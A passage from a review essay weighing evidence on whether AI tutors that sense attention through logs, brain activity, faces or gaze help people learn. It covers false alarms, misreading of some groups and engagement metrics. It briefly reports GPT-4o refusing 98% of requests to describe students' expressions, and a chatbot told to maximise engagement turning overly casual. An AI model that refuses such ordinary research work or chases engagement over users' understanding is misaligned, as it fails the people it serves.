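Conversation logs look more promising. Detectors for AutoTutor, an earlier tutor that taught by typed dialogue, used cues such as response times, answer quality and the tutor's own feedback. In tests, they distinguished boredom from a neutral state with up to 69% accuracy, and frustration from a neutral state with up to 78%, where guessing would get 50%. A log also contains the user's answers, which the assistant needs anyway to judge what the user knows.

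### Brain activity

*NeuroChat* (Baradari, Kosmyna and colleagues, 2025) describes a tutoring chatbot built around the engagement index from Zhang's plan, E = β / (α + θ). The user wears a headband with four recording electrodes. The faster β rhythms tend to strengthen during mental work, and the slower α and θ rhythms during rest or fatigue. Baradari and colleagues measure β at 11–20 cycles a second, α at 7–11 and θ at 4–7. Zhang's β band is wider, so the two systems could give different values for the same person at the same moment.

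Raw values differ from person to person, so each user first spends two minutes relaxing and two minutes on a word game, in which every word must begin with the last letter of the one before ("elephant", "tiger"). The lowest and highest values from these tasks become the ends of that person's scale:

E_norm = (E − E_min) / (E_max − E_min)

If a user's values ranged from 0.4 to 0.9 during calibration and average 0.65 over the latest 15 seconds, the user scores 0.5. The system freezes the score when the user starts typing, because movement disturbs the recording.

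A score of 0.5 places the user halfway between resting and playing a word game. It doesn't measure whether they follow the explanation. Baradari and colleagues cite research on medical students in which those who were struggling had the highest engagement. The researchers also found that their chatbot gave better replies when they told it to treat the "engagement" score as a measure of mental load. A user with a high score might be absorbed or overwhelmed, and only an overwhelmed user needs a simpler explanation.

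Published accuracy figures for detecting attention from brain activity can also be misleading. On one dataset, the original researchers reported an AUC of 0.88, but they trained and tested on recordings from the same people. Bodonhelyi and colleagues tested on people whose recordings weren't used for training and got 0.59. They reached 0.89 on another dataset, but it came from only 12 people doing a simple button-pressing task.

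More sensors don't necessarily solve the problem. For *EduGage* (2026), Leng, Eyal and colleagues recorded the heart activity, skin conductance, temperature, movement, brain activity and gaze of 16 students watching lessons. About once a minute, the students rated from 1 to 5 how hard it had been to pay attention. The best general model was off by 0.8 points on average, and it got 71% right when the researchers reduced the ratings to two categories.

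### Multimodal language models as judges

In one test, general-purpose models that understand images were, at best, little better than chance at judging students' engagement without special training. In *Zero-Shot Vision-Language Models for Classroom Engagement Recognition*, Goyal, Shah and Rao (2026) gave five such models, including GPT-4o, 300 webcam pictures of students and asked how engaged each student was. No model's agreement with human labels exceeded a kappa of about 0.10, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

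The models could interpret images reasonably well. Given pictures of whole classrooms, two of them reached a kappa of about 0.6, but the labels there came from visible acts such as raising a hand or using a phone. When Goyal and colleagues asked GPT-4o to describe an individual student's expression before rating it, the model refused 98% of the time. The test also used a single frame from each ten-second clip, which would make the task hard for a person too.

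Becquet, Lallé and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging Vision-Language Models to Detect Attention in Educational Videos*, gave more information to a newer model, Gemini 3 Flash. They showed it 20-second clips of a chemistry lesson with a red circle marking where the student had been looking. Gemini judged about 60% of roughly 1,000 clips correctly, while always answering "attentive" would have been right 80% of the time. That comparison is a little harsh, because always answering "attentive" would never detect a lapse, but Gemini was also close to chance when the researchers weighted attentive and inattentive clips equally.

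Gemini gave fluent reasons for its answers, for example that a student was attentive because their gaze stayed on the hazard symbols for 15 seconds. Becquet and colleagues suspect that the model tracked the gaze correctly but couldn't infer from it what the student was thinking. A user who heard such an explanation might well trust a judgement that was little better than a guess.

Developers have since released stronger models, which may do better. A detector trained on the chemistry data had outperformed Gemini, so the recordings contained information that Gemini missed. In *Can LLMs Reason About Attention?*, Platt, Nizamani and colleagues (2026) tried another approach, giving a language model the positions of students' bodies and their estimated gaze instead of the video. They report promising preliminary results, though the model struggled to reason about the layout of the room.

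### How many alarms are right

Even a fairly good detector can be wrong most of the times it raises an alarm. Suppose a listener's mind wanders in 25% of moments. The detector catches 70% of these (its sensitivity) and correctly stays quiet in 75% of attentive moments (its specificity). In 1,000 moments, this gives:

| | Mind wandering | Attentive | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 175 | 188 | 363 |
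| No alarm | 75 | 562 | 637 |
| Total | 250 | 750 | 1,000 |

Only 175 of the 363 alarms, or 48%, are right. The false alarms outnumber the true ones because there are three times as many attentive moments in which to make a mistake. In general,

share of alarms that are right = (sensitivity × r) / (sensitivity × r + (1 − specificity) × (1 − r))

where r is how often the state occurs. If the listener's mind wandered in only 10% of moments, the same detector would be right in 24% of its alarms. An explanation that holds people's attention well therefore makes the detector less trustworthy.

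These rates are illustrative, but the boredom detector from the physics game is a real example, with much worse results. It caught 58% of bored moments and raised false alarms in 36% of the others, and students were bored only about 4% of the time. In 1,000 moments, it would raise about 24 true alarms and 346 false ones, so roughly one alarm in fifteen would be right.

A developer could reduce false alarms by requiring stronger evidence before the detector raises an alarm, but it would then miss more lapses. Waiting for two alarms in a row would also help if the errors were random, but they often aren't, because a user who habitually looks at the ceiling to think will set off the detector repeatedly.

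At the illustrative rates, a detector that checked every 30 seconds would raise about 14 alarms in a 20-minute explanation, half of them false. Most users would put up with that many brief pauses for a while, but probably not that many questions. If the assistant cut material in response to alarms, about half the cuts would happen while the user was listening. So the evidence for premise 2 may be good enough to justify a pause or an occasional question, but it is far too weak to justify cutting material.

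### Do faces show emotions?

Better cameras and models would reduce some of these errors, but some psychologists argue that they would not be enough to make reading faces reliable. Lisa Feldman Barrett and colleagues made the best-known case for this in *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered* (2019), a review of research on whether facial movements reveal emotions.

They accept that people scowl when angry and smile when happy more often than chance would predict. But angry people often don't scowl, and people also scowl when they are concentrating or confused. How people express an emotion also varies with culture and situation, and even between people in the same situation. A scowl is therefore weak evidence of anger unless the observer knows a good deal about the context. Bosch and colleagues cite an experiment by Hoque and colleagues in which people smiled in 90% of cases of real frustration,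 but in only 10% of cases when they were acting frustrated. A detector trained on the acted cases would have learned that frustrated people rarely smile, although the people who were really frustrated in that experiment usually did.

Alan Cowen, Dacher Keltner and others reply that research has focused on too few emotions and on stereotyped poses. In 2021, Cowen and colleagues published an analysis of six million videos from 144 countries, using a model trained to recognise 16 kinds of facial expression. Particular expressions tended to appear in similar situations around the world, which is hard to explain if faces carry little information. However, the analysis didn't establish what any individual felt. The 16 expressions included concentration, confusion and interest, but not boredom.

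Developers can also reply that a detector can combine many weak cues with the context, as people do, so it doesn't need each expression to match a single emotion. Bosch's detectors beat chance, so the face must carry some information about emotion.

The two sides mostly agree that faces carry some information, but disagree about how much. An assistant would need enough to judge one person at one moment, and the results for boredom suggest that faces don't provide it. The long dispute over anger and fear may make boredom detection look better supported than it is, because researchers have studied those emotions for decades. Bosch and colleagues considered it an open question whether states such as boredom and confusion have comparable links to the face at all.

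### Who gets misread

Average accuracy can hide large differences between people. The classroom evidence on ethnicity is fairly reassuring. Bosch and colleagues trained detectors on students whom researchers perceived as white and tested them on the other students, then did the reverse. The average AUC was 0.72, well above chance, although accuracy fell for engagement and frustration. They had too few students to analyze the other ethnic groups separately, so they could have missed a problem affecting one of them.

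In a 2018 study of photographs of professional basketball players, Lauren Rhue found that one commercial emotion-recognition product rated Black players as angrier than white players even when they were smiling to the same degree. An assistant that relied on such a product could mistake a Black user's neutral face for frustration and simplify an explanation that needed no change.

Detectors without cameras can also fail on groups they weren't trained on. Bosch and colleagues cite research on log-based detectors for urban, suburban and rural students. Detectors trained on all three groups had an average AUC of 0.65, but those trained on one group and tested on another had an AUC of 0.52, close to the 0.5 expected from guessing.

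A detector's alarms can also be less reliable for one group than another even when it is equally accurate for both. In the physics game, observers judged girls to be frustrated 17.5% of the time and boys 7.4%. If the frustration detector had the same sensitivity and specificity for both, about 25% of its alarms for girls would be correct, compared with 11% for boys.

The effect of culture is harder to isolate. Bodonhelyi and colleagues describe detectors trained on the faces of American readers. These reached an F1 of about 0.46 on similar readers and between 0.25 and 0.35 on Koreans watching an online lecture. The drop could have several causes, because the country, task and setting all changed, and mind wandering was also less frequent in the Korean data.

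Physical differences between people affect the measurements. In the Chiasm test, gaze tracking was less accurate on every check for people who wore glasses and for people whose eyes were less open. The region people lived in made no reliable difference. Conditions that affect eye movement could cause larger errors. Facial paralysis or Parkinson's disease can leave an interested person's face nearly still.

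Some systems look for signs of inattention that can be misleading. *Vision Large Language Models Are Good Noise Handlers in Engagement Analysis* (2025) lists questions for judging a student's engagement from video, including whether the student is "fidgeting restlessly", barely opens their eyes or frequently glances away. People with ADHD often fidget, and some evidence suggests that they do better on demanding tasks when they move more. Autistic people may look away to listen, and a 2018 meta-analysis by Dominic Trevisan and colleagues found that they produce facial expressions less often and for less time than non-autistic people. A system that treated these signs as inattention would tend to misjudge both groups.

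How often attention detectors misread neurodivergent people is largely unknown. Bodonhelyi and colleagues left neurodivergent participants out of two of their gaze datasets to keep the results comparable. They also cite a 2025 study in which detectors tailored to individuals worked better across a mixed group of learners, including neurodivergent ones. Tailoring might solve much of the problem, but the assistant would first need to collect labelled examples from each user, most likely by interrupting them to ask whether they are paying attention.

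### Self-report as the standard

Most accuracy figures for detecting mind wandering measure how well the detector agrees with people's own reports of whether their minds wandered. Researchers have little choice but to use these reports because, as Bodonhelyi and colleagues note, no behaviour or brain signal identifies mind wandering with certainty. The reports can be wrong in several ways.

Chandran and colleagues suspect that some of their physics learners gave answers that made them look good. The students in Becquet's chemistry data rated their attention at particular points after the video had finished, so they had to rely on memory. A "yes" to a prompt doesn't show when the lapse began, so researchers have to choose how many seconds before it to label as mind wandering. If they choose 30 and the lapse lasted five, most of that training example is mislabeled.

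The question students are asked also affects what the detector learns to detect. Leng and colleagues asked how difficult it had been to pay attention, and they point out that a student can be deeply engaged with demanding material and still find it hard to stay focused. A detector trained on those answers might flag the people who were working hardest as inattentive. Bosch and colleagues used observers instead, which avoids relying on students' memory and honesty, but observers can only judge what they can see.

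Mistaken labels can make a detector look less accurate than it is. If 10% of people's answers about whether they were daydreaming were wrong at random, a perfect detector would appear to be 90% accurate. Mistaken labels can also make a detector look more accurate than it is, if it learns to recognise people who tend to admit to daydreaming.

Detectors' estimates have predicted how much people learn, which suggests that they pick up something real. Hutt and colleagues cite earlier work in which a gaze detector's estimates of mind wandering were related to readers' comprehension. Researchers could also train detectors to predict wrong answers on a later test, which is closer to what an assistant needs to pace its explanations, but Bodonhelyi and colleagues found that few had tried.

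## Comprehension: does reacting to lost attention help people learn?

Premise 3 is that adjusting the pace to the user's state improves comprehension. Researchers have tested something close to this with tutors, reading programs and a storytelling robot that react when a learner's attention seems to lapse. In several of these trials, some learners knew more afterwards. It is harder to tell whether this was because the systems sensed their attention, since the systems mostly react by asking a question or repeating a point, which can also help people who were paying attention.

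### The yoked control

Suppose an assistant asks borrowers to explain adjustable rates whenever its detector reports a lapse, and they remember more than borrowers who hear the explanation straight through. The sensors may not have helped, because recalling something makes it easier to recall again, explaining it in one's own words deepens understanding, and a break gives people time to think. Mills, Gregg and colleagues (2020) give similar reasons in *Eye-Mind reader* for not comparing an attention-aware system with uninterrupted reading.

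They used a yoked control instead. Each person using the adaptive system has a partner who gets the same interventions at the same points, regardless of the partner's own attention. If the detector makes the program question Anna after pages 4, 9 and 21, Ben gets questions after the same pages. The questions are timed to Anna's lapses in attention, not Ben's, so if people in Anna's position learn more than people in Ben's, the timing probably explains it.

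A little algebra shows what this comparison can detect. Let a be the average benefit of a question asked during a lapse, and b the benefit of one asked while the person is following. A share h of the adaptive group's questions come during lapses. For the yoked group the share is r, which is simply how often people lapse. Then:

adaptive benefit per question = h × a + (1 − h) × b

yoked benefit per question = r × a + (1 − r) × b

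difference = (h − r) × (a − b)

The illustrative detector from the discussion of false alarms was right in 48% of its alarms when minds wandered 25% of the time, so h − r is 0.23. A perfect detector would make it 0.75, so a trial with the imperfect one would show less than a third of the benefit that perfect timing could achieve. Small trials will often miss an effect that size. The difference shrinks further if a dull paragraph makes both partners' minds wander at once, because the yoked partner's question is then well timed too.

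Under this formula, the adaptive group can do better than the yoked control group either because well-timed questions help (a is large) or because badly timed ones do harm (b is below zero), and the design doesn't distinguish the two. The comparison also doesn't show whether the system beats pauses and questions at sensible fixed places, which a developer deciding whether to add a camera would want to know.

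### Calling people back

GazeTutor, a biology tutor, treated five seconds without a gaze reading as inattention. It then broke off mid-sentence, said something like "I'm over here, you know", and started the sentence again. In *Gaze tutor* (D'Mello, Olney and colleagues, 2012), 48 students studied four topics, some with these reactions switched on and some with them off. With the reactions on, students looked back at the tutor and learned more, as measured by questions that required deep reasoning. Their reported motivation and engagement hardly changed.

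*I Feel Your Pain*, a 2014 review by D'Mello, Blanchard and colleagues of tutors that respond to emotion, adds that the calls for attention worked less well over time. Overall gains were small for students of average scholastic aptitude, much larger for those with high aptitude and somewhat lower for those with low aptitude. The trial's comparison was a tutor that never reacted, so we can't tell how much of the benefit came from catching lapses and how much from hearing some sentences twice.

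*Pay Attention! Designing Adaptive Agents that Monitor and Improve User Engagement* (Szafir and Mutlu, 2012) came closer to testing the timing. A humanlike robot told 30 people a ten-minute Japanese folk tale while a $199 headset recorded their brain activity. Software calculated the engagement index from Zhang's plan and checked 15-second stretches for drops. For ten people, the robot responded to a drop by raising its voice and gesturing with its arms. For another ten, it did this at random moments, as many times as in the most recent session where it had responded to drops. For the rest, it told the story without these cues. Everyone then answered 14 questions about the story.

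| When the robot raised its voice and gestured | Average correct answers out of 14 |
|---|---|
| Never | 6.30 |
| At random moments | 7.44 |
| When engagement dropped | 9.00 |

For premise 3, the comparison with random cues matters more than the 43% advantage over the robot that gave no cues, which Szafir and Mutlu emphasise. The advantage over random cues was about one and a half answers (p = 0.118). A gap at least this large would turn up about 12% of the time if timing made no difference. Timing may well have helped, but ten people per group are too few to show it.

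The robot raised its voice and waved its arm, but it didn't repeat anything or change the story. These cues closely resemble the hooks in Zhang's plan, so if the advantage is real, catching people's attention can sometimes help them remember what they hear. But people answered the questions minutes after the story, so the trial doesn't show how long they remembered it.

The affect-sensitive version of AutoTutor, the typed-dialogue tutor, detected boredom, confusion and frustration from conversation logs, posture and facial features, and responded with sympathy and encouragement. It might tell a mildly bored student that "this stuff can be kind of dull sometimes" and promise to help them get through it. In the trial that the 2014 review describes, 84 learners had two 30-minute sessions with either this version or the ordinary one.

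Students who knew little about the subject learned more from the sympathetic tutor than from the ordinary one, but only in the second session. Students who already knew more learned less from it in the first session. Encouragement probably reassures struggling students but delays the others. The trial had no group that received sympathy at random moments, so the detector may not have mattered.

Kate Forbes-Riley and Diane Litman's physics tutor was designed to detect uncertainty in students' voices. When a student gave a correct answer hesitantly, it added an explanation or follow-up questions. Of the 72 students, one group received these additions when they sounded unsure, another at random, and a third not at all. The first group learned slightly more, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. D'Mello and colleagues report that the tutor had fewer chances to respond because of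 errors in detecting uncertainty.

They also mention a tutor that estimated students' feelings from how long they spent on a problem and how many steps they used, then sent them motivational messages. The 80 students in that trial preferred the tutor with the messages but learned no more from it. A developer who only asked them which version they liked would have wrongly concluded that the messages helped them learn.

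### Questions timed to lapses

Two reading experiments tested timing more directly. Both used research-grade eye trackers and a 57-page text from 1895 about soap bubbles, which the researchers chose partly because it was dull.

In *Zone out no more* (2017), D'Mello, Mills and colleagues tested 104 students in 52 yoked pairs. Whenever an adaptive reader turned a page, the detector estimated the probability that their mind had wandered. The program used that probability, subject to some limits, as the chance of interrupting with a multiple-choice question about a fact on the page. If readers got the question wrong, the program encouraged them to reread the page and then asked another. The researchers had first tried a fixed cut-off, but it gave some readers many questions and others almost none. Readers received 16 interventions on average.

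On questions they hadn't seen before, adaptive readers scored 57.6% and yoked readers 58.1%, so the timing made no overall difference. D'Mello and colleagues then divided the pages according to how likely the detector thought it was that each partner's mind had wandered:

| Whose mind had probably wandered | Adaptive readers' score | Yoked readers' score |
|---|---|---|
| Neither partner's | 60.4% | 62.3% |
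| Only the yoked reader's | 64.3% | 48.9% |
| Only the adaptive reader's | 53.5% | 56.6% |
| Both partners' | 52.2% | 51.5% |

The one reliable difference came on pages where only the yoked reader's mind had wandered. Its size was d = 0.47, where

d = (average of one group − average of the other) / standard deviation

This gap isn't surprising, because it compares attentive readers with inattentive ones. On pages where only the adaptive reader's mind had wandered, the adaptive readers did nearly as well as their attentive partners, as we'd expect if the questions had made up for the lapses in attention. But the adaptive readers still scored about nine points lower on pages where their minds had probably wandered than on pages where they hadn't, so the questions made up for those lapses at most partly.

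The questions also changed how people read. In interviews, some students said they had started skimming for keywords likely to appear in a question, and many scanned for the answer when the program told them to reread. If an assistant quizzed a borrower on isolated figures, the borrower might similarly remember the opening rate without understanding why it ends.

For Eye-Mind Reader, the second program, Mills and colleagues replaced the factual questions with requests for an explanation. They divided the text into 15 sections, each covering one idea, and let the program interrupt only at the end of a section. A reader might have to type an explanation of when water will run through a sieve. The program compared the words with those in model answers, and readers with weak explanations had to reread the section and try again. They did this about five times each. Afterwards, readers answered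 questions about facts in the text and questions that required inferences, and they answered new questions a week later.

| Test | Whole text: adaptive and yoked | After the first interruption: adaptive and yoked |
|---|---|---|
| Facts, same day | 68.7% and 69.8% | 70.6% and 73.1% |
| Inferences, same day | 47.2% and 47.6% | 48.4% and 47.1% |
| Facts, a week later | 55.9% and 52.9% | 58.2% and 52.2% |
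| Inferences, a week later | 43.6% and 39.4% | 44.9% and 38.9% |

None of the differences for the whole text was reliable. Mills and colleagues then excluded the 19% of questions that covered what each pair had read before its first interruption, because both partners had read that part under identical conditions. In this analysis, the adaptive readers scored six points higher after a week on both kinds of question (d = 0.352 for facts and 0.307 for inferences).

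Leaving those questions out was reasonable, since the choice depended on when the interruptions came and not on anyone's scores. The evidence is still weak. The p-values were 0.031 and 0.040, and neither result would remain significant after a standard correction for the four comparisons in the analysis. Only 70 of the 113 participants counted in the results, because the analysis needed both members of a pair to complete the delayed test.

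It is also unclear whether the program mostly caught people whose minds were wandering. If it had, the adaptive readers' first explanations should have been worse than those of the yoked readers, many of whom would have been attentive, but they were no worse. The adaptive readers did improve more after rereading, by 0.14 on a scale from 0 to 1 compared with 0.07, which fits the idea that they had missed something the first time.

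*A Real-Time Mind Wandering Intervention during Reading* (Mills, 2016), a dissertation on what seems to be an earlier test of the same system, included a third group that the later article lacks. This group got plain breaks at the points where adaptive readers had to explain something. The adaptive readers again understood more in the long term than the yoked readers, but not more than the group that got breaks.

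The advantage over the yoked readers was also clearest for parts of the text where the program hadn't interrupted anyone, so it can't have come from questions about those parts. Badly timed questions may have hurt the yoked readers, perhaps by breaking their train of thought, more than well-timed ones helped the adaptive readers. In the formula's terms, b may have been negative. If so, sensors would be useful mainly for detecting when an assistant shouldn't interrupt. An assistant could get much of that benefit without sensors by stopping only at natural breaks and letting the user decide when to go on.

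### A spoken tutor in the classroom

Guru explains biology aloud, so it is more like a voice assistant than the reading programs are. Before designing its responses, Hutt and colleagues asked 25 high-school students what brought their attention back in class, and about a third mentioned hearing the teacher say their name. Three teachers also recommended using students' names and asking questions. So when Guru's gaze detector indicated a lapse in attention, the tutor either repeated its last point or asked a question about it, and about half the time it used the student's name. It waited for a gap in its own speech before responding and left at least 90 seconds between responses.

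In the first classroom study, with 103 students, the estimated probability of mind wandering fell from 0.60 in the ten seconds before an intervention to 0.10 in the ten seconds after. Some of that fall was to be expected whatever Guru did, because the tutor stepped in when the estimate was high, and a high but unreliable estimate will usually be lower the next time. Using names made no detectable difference, and questions worked about as well as repetition.

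The second study measured learning. Hutt and colleagues randomly assigned 184 students to three versions of Guru: 107 to the adaptive one, 41 to one that intervened at random times, and 36 to one that never intervened. Each student studied three topics, took a test after each, and three weeks later filled in from memory the missing words in a summary of each topic.

The groups did equally well on tests right after the lessons. Three weeks later, students did better with the adaptive version only if they had both known little beforehand (about one or two of six questions correct before the lesson) and received exactly one intervention in a session.

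This result is weak evidence because the students' own attention helped determine who was in the group, which undermines the comparability that random assignment provides. Students who received exactly one intervention had drifted enough to set off the detector once but not twice. The group therefore excluded the students who drifted most, while the two comparison groups still included such students. Someone who drifts once in a lesson may remember more than someone who drifts throughout, with or without Guru's help.

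The eye trackers ran in all three groups, so the researchers could have made a fairer comparison by picking out the students in the group without interventions whose gaze would have triggered exactly one. Dividing students by both prior knowledge and number of interventions also makes it more likely that a difference will appear somewhere by chance.

Comparing the whole groups would have made any benefit harder to detect, since 155 of Guru's 327 adaptive sessions contained no intervention. Hutt and colleagues suggest that students who needed several interventions may have lacked interest in the topic, which a light reminder wouldn't fix. That's plausible, but the study can't distinguish it from the simpler explanation that these students learned less because they were paying less attention.

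### Help that waits until the end

Danry and colleagues avoided the problem of when to interrupt by having their gaze-aware assistant wait until the person had finished reading. Their trial, with 36 people, is one of the few to test a modern language model in this role. Each participant read two passages, and discussed one with the gaze-aware assistant and the other with an assistant that had the text and the same instructions but no record of their gaze. Both assistants guessed what the reader had found difficult and checked the guess before explaining. The comparison therefore isolates the effect of the gaze record.

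Participants recalled 96.3% of the tested facts after using the gaze-aware assistant and 88.9% after using the other one. With 36 participants and three facts per passage, that is 104 of 108 facts compared with 96. The difference was statistically reliable, but both scores were so close to the maximum that the test may have been too easy to show a larger benefit. Scores did not differ reliably on a question about the meaning of a term (83.3% and 77.8%) or on questions that required applying the ideas (51.9% and 49.1%). Participants took all the tests in the same session, so the study doesn't show whether they remembered the extra facts later.

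Readers also said less to the gaze-aware assistant, 57 words on average compared with 83, perhaps because they didn't have to explain where they had got stuck. That is a benefit for someone who just wants to understand a paragraph and move on, even if their test score stays the same.

Interviews showed that the assistant sometimes mistook rereading for a sign of struggle. One participant complained that "those were the parts I understood the best". Others had skimmed a passage because they already knew the subject, and the assistant treated this as a sign that they needed help. One person struggled with how the Earth's plates relate to the layer beneath them, which the assistant could not have identified from any single word on the page. Because the assistant asked before explaining, readers could correct it, which limited the harm from these mistakes.

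For the harder passages, participants rated the guesses made without gaze data about as accurate as those made with it. This makes sense because a sentence full of unfamiliar terms will trouble most readers, and a language model can identify such a sentence from the text alone.

Attention readings can also help choose what people review later. *ARTFul* (Szafir and Mutlu, 2013) proposed this for recorded lectures that students watch at home. AttentiveReview, a similar system for phones, estimated learners' heart rates through the camera and used them to judge which lecture each person had found hardest. In a trial with 32 people, those who reviewed only that lecture learned about as much as those who reviewed everything, in a third of the review time. The trial was too small to show that the two ways of reviewing were equally effective, but it suggests that sensing might save people time.

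*Zone out no more*, D'Mello and colleagues' paper on the trial, questions whether AttentiveReview responds to attention at all, since it estimates difficulty. Difficulty may be a better guide to pace than attention, since people's minds wander when material is too easy as well as when it is too hard.

### What the reviews add

Reviews of the wider field don't settle whether reacting to lost attention helps people learn. *Evaluating Recent Advances in Affective Intelligent Tutoring Systems* (Fernández-Herrero, 2024) is a scoping review of tutors that respond to students' emotions. It maps what researchers have tried but doesn't calculate an average effect. A 2026 meta-analysis, *Does Artificial Intelligence-Powered Educational Agents Affect Students' Learning?*, does calculate one, but for AI teaching agents in general, not specifically those that sense attention. Across 37 studies, the average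 benefit was g = 0.255 (plausible range 0.060 to 0.450), on a scale similar to d.

An assistant that explains things well may already provide a benefit of about that size, and sensing attention would have to add to it. In the same meta-analysis, studies lasting less than a week found almost no benefit (0.067), while those lasting 10 to 15 weeks found a large one (1.008). The long studies may have differed in other ways, but the contrast is a reason not to dismiss attention-adaptive systems because of trials that mostly let people use them for only an hour or two. It is equally possible that people would tire of reminders to pay attention, since GazeTutor's were already losing some of their effect by the end of the experiment.

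### Who gains, and how soon

Different students benefited in different trials. GazeTutor helped students with high aptitude most, while AutoTutor's sympathy and Guru's reminders seemed to help students who knew little. These findings could all be true, since a student with high aptitude can be new to a subject. The tutors also responded in different ways. Repeating a sentence helps a student who would have understood it if they had been listening, but a student who listened and didn't understand needs a different sentence.

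Still, researchers who divide small samples by aptitude, knowledge, gender and session will find some differences by chance. D'Mello and colleagues concluded in a 2014 review that the benefits of these tutors almost always depended on the learner or the situation, and took this as a reason to tailor the responses more closely. The same finding could also mean that many average effects were too small to detect, and that researchers were mistaking chance differences for real ones.

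The evidence about delay is similar. Eye-Mind Reader's advantage appeared after a week and Guru's after three, but neither appeared straight after the lesson. Mills and colleagues suggest that the brain needs time to consolidate what people have learned. Other research provides good evidence that some ways of studying, such as self-testing, help more later than immediately. But both delayed results come from overlapping teams of researchers and rely on analyses of only part of the data. The robot and the gaze-aware assistant improved recall on the same day, and neither trial tested it later.

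A quick question at the end of an explanation is a poor measure of whether an assistant's pacing worked, because it doesn't test whether people will remember the explanation later. A borrower, for example, has to remember the warning about rate rises when comparing loan offers the following week.

### Remedies that need no sensor

Teaching can get some of the same benefits without monitoring anyone. Mills and colleagues cite an experiment by Karl Szpunar and others in which short quizzes during video lectures cut mind wandering from about 40% to 20%. The quizzes were for everybody, whether or not their minds had wandered.

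Giving people a reason to care can also help. In an experiment by Amber Strain and Sidney D'Mello, 93 people studied the US Constitution and Bill of Rights for 45 minutes. Some had to pretend they were checking the document for errors to win a copy-editing job with a leading law firm. They felt more engaged and learned more than people who just read it. They also learned more than people who looked for errors without the job story, so the story itself seems to have mattered. An assistant could do something similar by starting with a question about what the user needs to decide.

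This remedy can backfire if the material is too hard. The 2014 review cites a study by Amanda Durik and Judith Harackiewicz in which less competent students were told how relevant some mathematics was to their lives. This made them value it less, apparently because they found the message threatening. A bored borrower who can't follow the arithmetic may not want another reminder of how much money is at stake.

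Confusion may sometimes help people learn, which is another reason for an assistant not to simplify an explanation as soon as someone looks puzzled. In two experiments, with 63 and 76 learners, animated characters discussed flawed scientific studies and were sometimes scripted to contradict each other. Students who were confused by the contradictions did substantially better on later tests, while the contradictions made no difference to students who weren't confused. Confused and unconfused students may have differed in other ways, so this result has some of the same weakness as Guru's.

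### Pace itself

Almost none of these studies varied pace alone. GazeTutor and Guru repeated sentences, but GazeTutor also scolded students for looking away, and Guru used their names and told them the material would be on the quiz. The reading programs combined pauses with questions and rereading. Forbes-Riley and Litman's tutor added detail and follow-up questions. AutoTutor encouraged people, and the robot raised its voice. When such a system works, it's hard to tell how much of the benefit came from slowing down.

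One group in Mills's dissertation got plain breaks, which is the closest thing to a test of pace alone. These readers did about as well as those who had to explain the text, but the timing of their breaks depended on someone else's attention.

All these systems also respond to a lapse by adding something or asking the learner for more effort. None speeds up, leaves out detail or ends the explanation because the learner seems bored. The trials therefore give Premise 3 some support if the assistant pauses at a natural break, asks the user to explain a point, or offers help after the explanation is over. They provide no evidence that a user would understand the loan better, or even as well, if the assistant cut the explanation short when the user looked away.

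## Engagement: why it can rise without learning, and what happens when it becomes the goal

Premise 4 is that the system aims at comprehension, not at attention itself. Researchers who build these systems often say they aim to raise engagement, but that word covers several kinds of involvement, and some of these can increase without people learning anything.

Studies measure engagement in different ways. *Access is Not Enough* (Robinson, Gormley and colleagues, 2026) counted the stories that children read in a reading app. *StudentBench* (Northcutt, Hasmani and colleagues, 2026) counted the messages that students sent to an AI tutor. NeuroChat (Baradari and colleagues) estimated attention and effort from brain activity. Users may define engagement differently again. *E3Sense* (2026) asked people who had just watched a series of videos what engagement meant to them, because standard questionnaires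 fix the definition in advance.

| Kind of engagement | Usual measure | How it can rise without learning |
|---|---|---|
| Use | Minutes, return visits | The explanation takes longer than it needs to |
| Activity | Messages sent, questions answered | The user chats, guesses or asks the same thing again |
| Interest | Ratings, interviews | The assistant is funny or flattering |
| Mental effort | An index of brain activity | The material is confusing |

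A borrower who doesn't understand adjustable rates may stay longer, ask more questions and think harder, and so score well on three of these four measures.

### NeuroChat: a higher index and the same quiz scores

Baradari and colleagues had people spend 20 minutes learning about *Tyrannosaurus rex* and another 20 on the Taiping Rebellion, a civil war in nineteenth-century China. Participants used NeuroChat for one topic and an ordinary chatbot for the other, without knowing that either adapted to them. The analysis covered 24 people.

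NeuroChat added the user's latest engagement score to each message without showing it to the user. The language model had standing instructions that explained how to interpret the score and suggested varying the depth, format and style of its replies. They didn't specify how to respond to particular scores, such as 0.3 or 0.7, because pilot users had differed too much in what they found helpful.

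When early instructions asked the model to optimise for engagement, its replies were often too casual and upbeat, until the researchers described the score as mental load instead. The headset and the calculation hadn't changed, so the difference came from the instructions. Inspecting the sensors therefore can't settle Premise 4.

The index was 0.186 standard deviations higher with NeuroChat, measured against each person's own average and spread (p = 0.063). In interviews, many participants said they had changed their approach in the second session because they knew a quiz was coming. When the researchers adjusted for session order, the difference was 0.216 (p = 0.029). The adjustment is reasonable, but they made it in response to the interviews, so the evidence is somewhat weaker than the second p-value suggests.

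Participants scored 61.02% on the quiz after using NeuroChat and 60.66% after using the ordinary chatbot. Their essays averaged 18.27 points with NeuroChat and 17.69 with the ordinary chatbot. Neither difference was reliable, but the trial had so few participants that it could easily have missed a modest benefit.

The quiz could also have missed a loss in learning, because the researchers left out questions about anything that hadn't come up in a participant's chat. A chatbot that covered less material in a livelier way would not have lowered anyone's score. Participants found NeuroChat's replies less dense with information, and two said its facts were harder to memorise. But 14 of the 24 described it as more lifelike, creative or engaging, and one compared it to a tour guide.

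Baradari and colleagues suggest that engagement might help later by keeping people motivated. That is plausible for someone studying a subject for months, but it matters less to a borrower who needs to understand one contract this week.

### The most engaging system taught less

In a 2026 MIT project, *Comparing Interaction Strategies for AI systems in a Learning Context*, Clin Deffarges, Kosmyna and Maes found a wider gap. Fifty people watched a video about nuclear safety protocols, took a test, practised with one of three AI systems and took another test straight afterwards. One system was an unrestricted chatbot, and another gave hints but withheld final answers. The third didn't converse, but made its questions easier or harder according to the user's brain activity.

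The adaptive system produced the highest engagement index (p = 0.018), but the unrestricted chatbot produced the largest test gains, with a large advantage over each of the other two (d above 0.80). A developer who chose the system with the highest engagement would have rejected the one whose users learned the most, at least by this test.

Clin Deffarges and colleagues warn against concluding that unrestricted chatbots teach better. Most people who used one asked it for answers, and the researchers attribute their success to taking the test so soon afterwards. The researchers may be right, since people can quickly forget answers they look up without effort. But nobody took a later test, so we don't know whether the other groups would have caught up.

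The higher index may simply reflect the effort of answering harder questions. Some of that effort may have been useful, but the people who answered those questions didn't learn more in the time they had.

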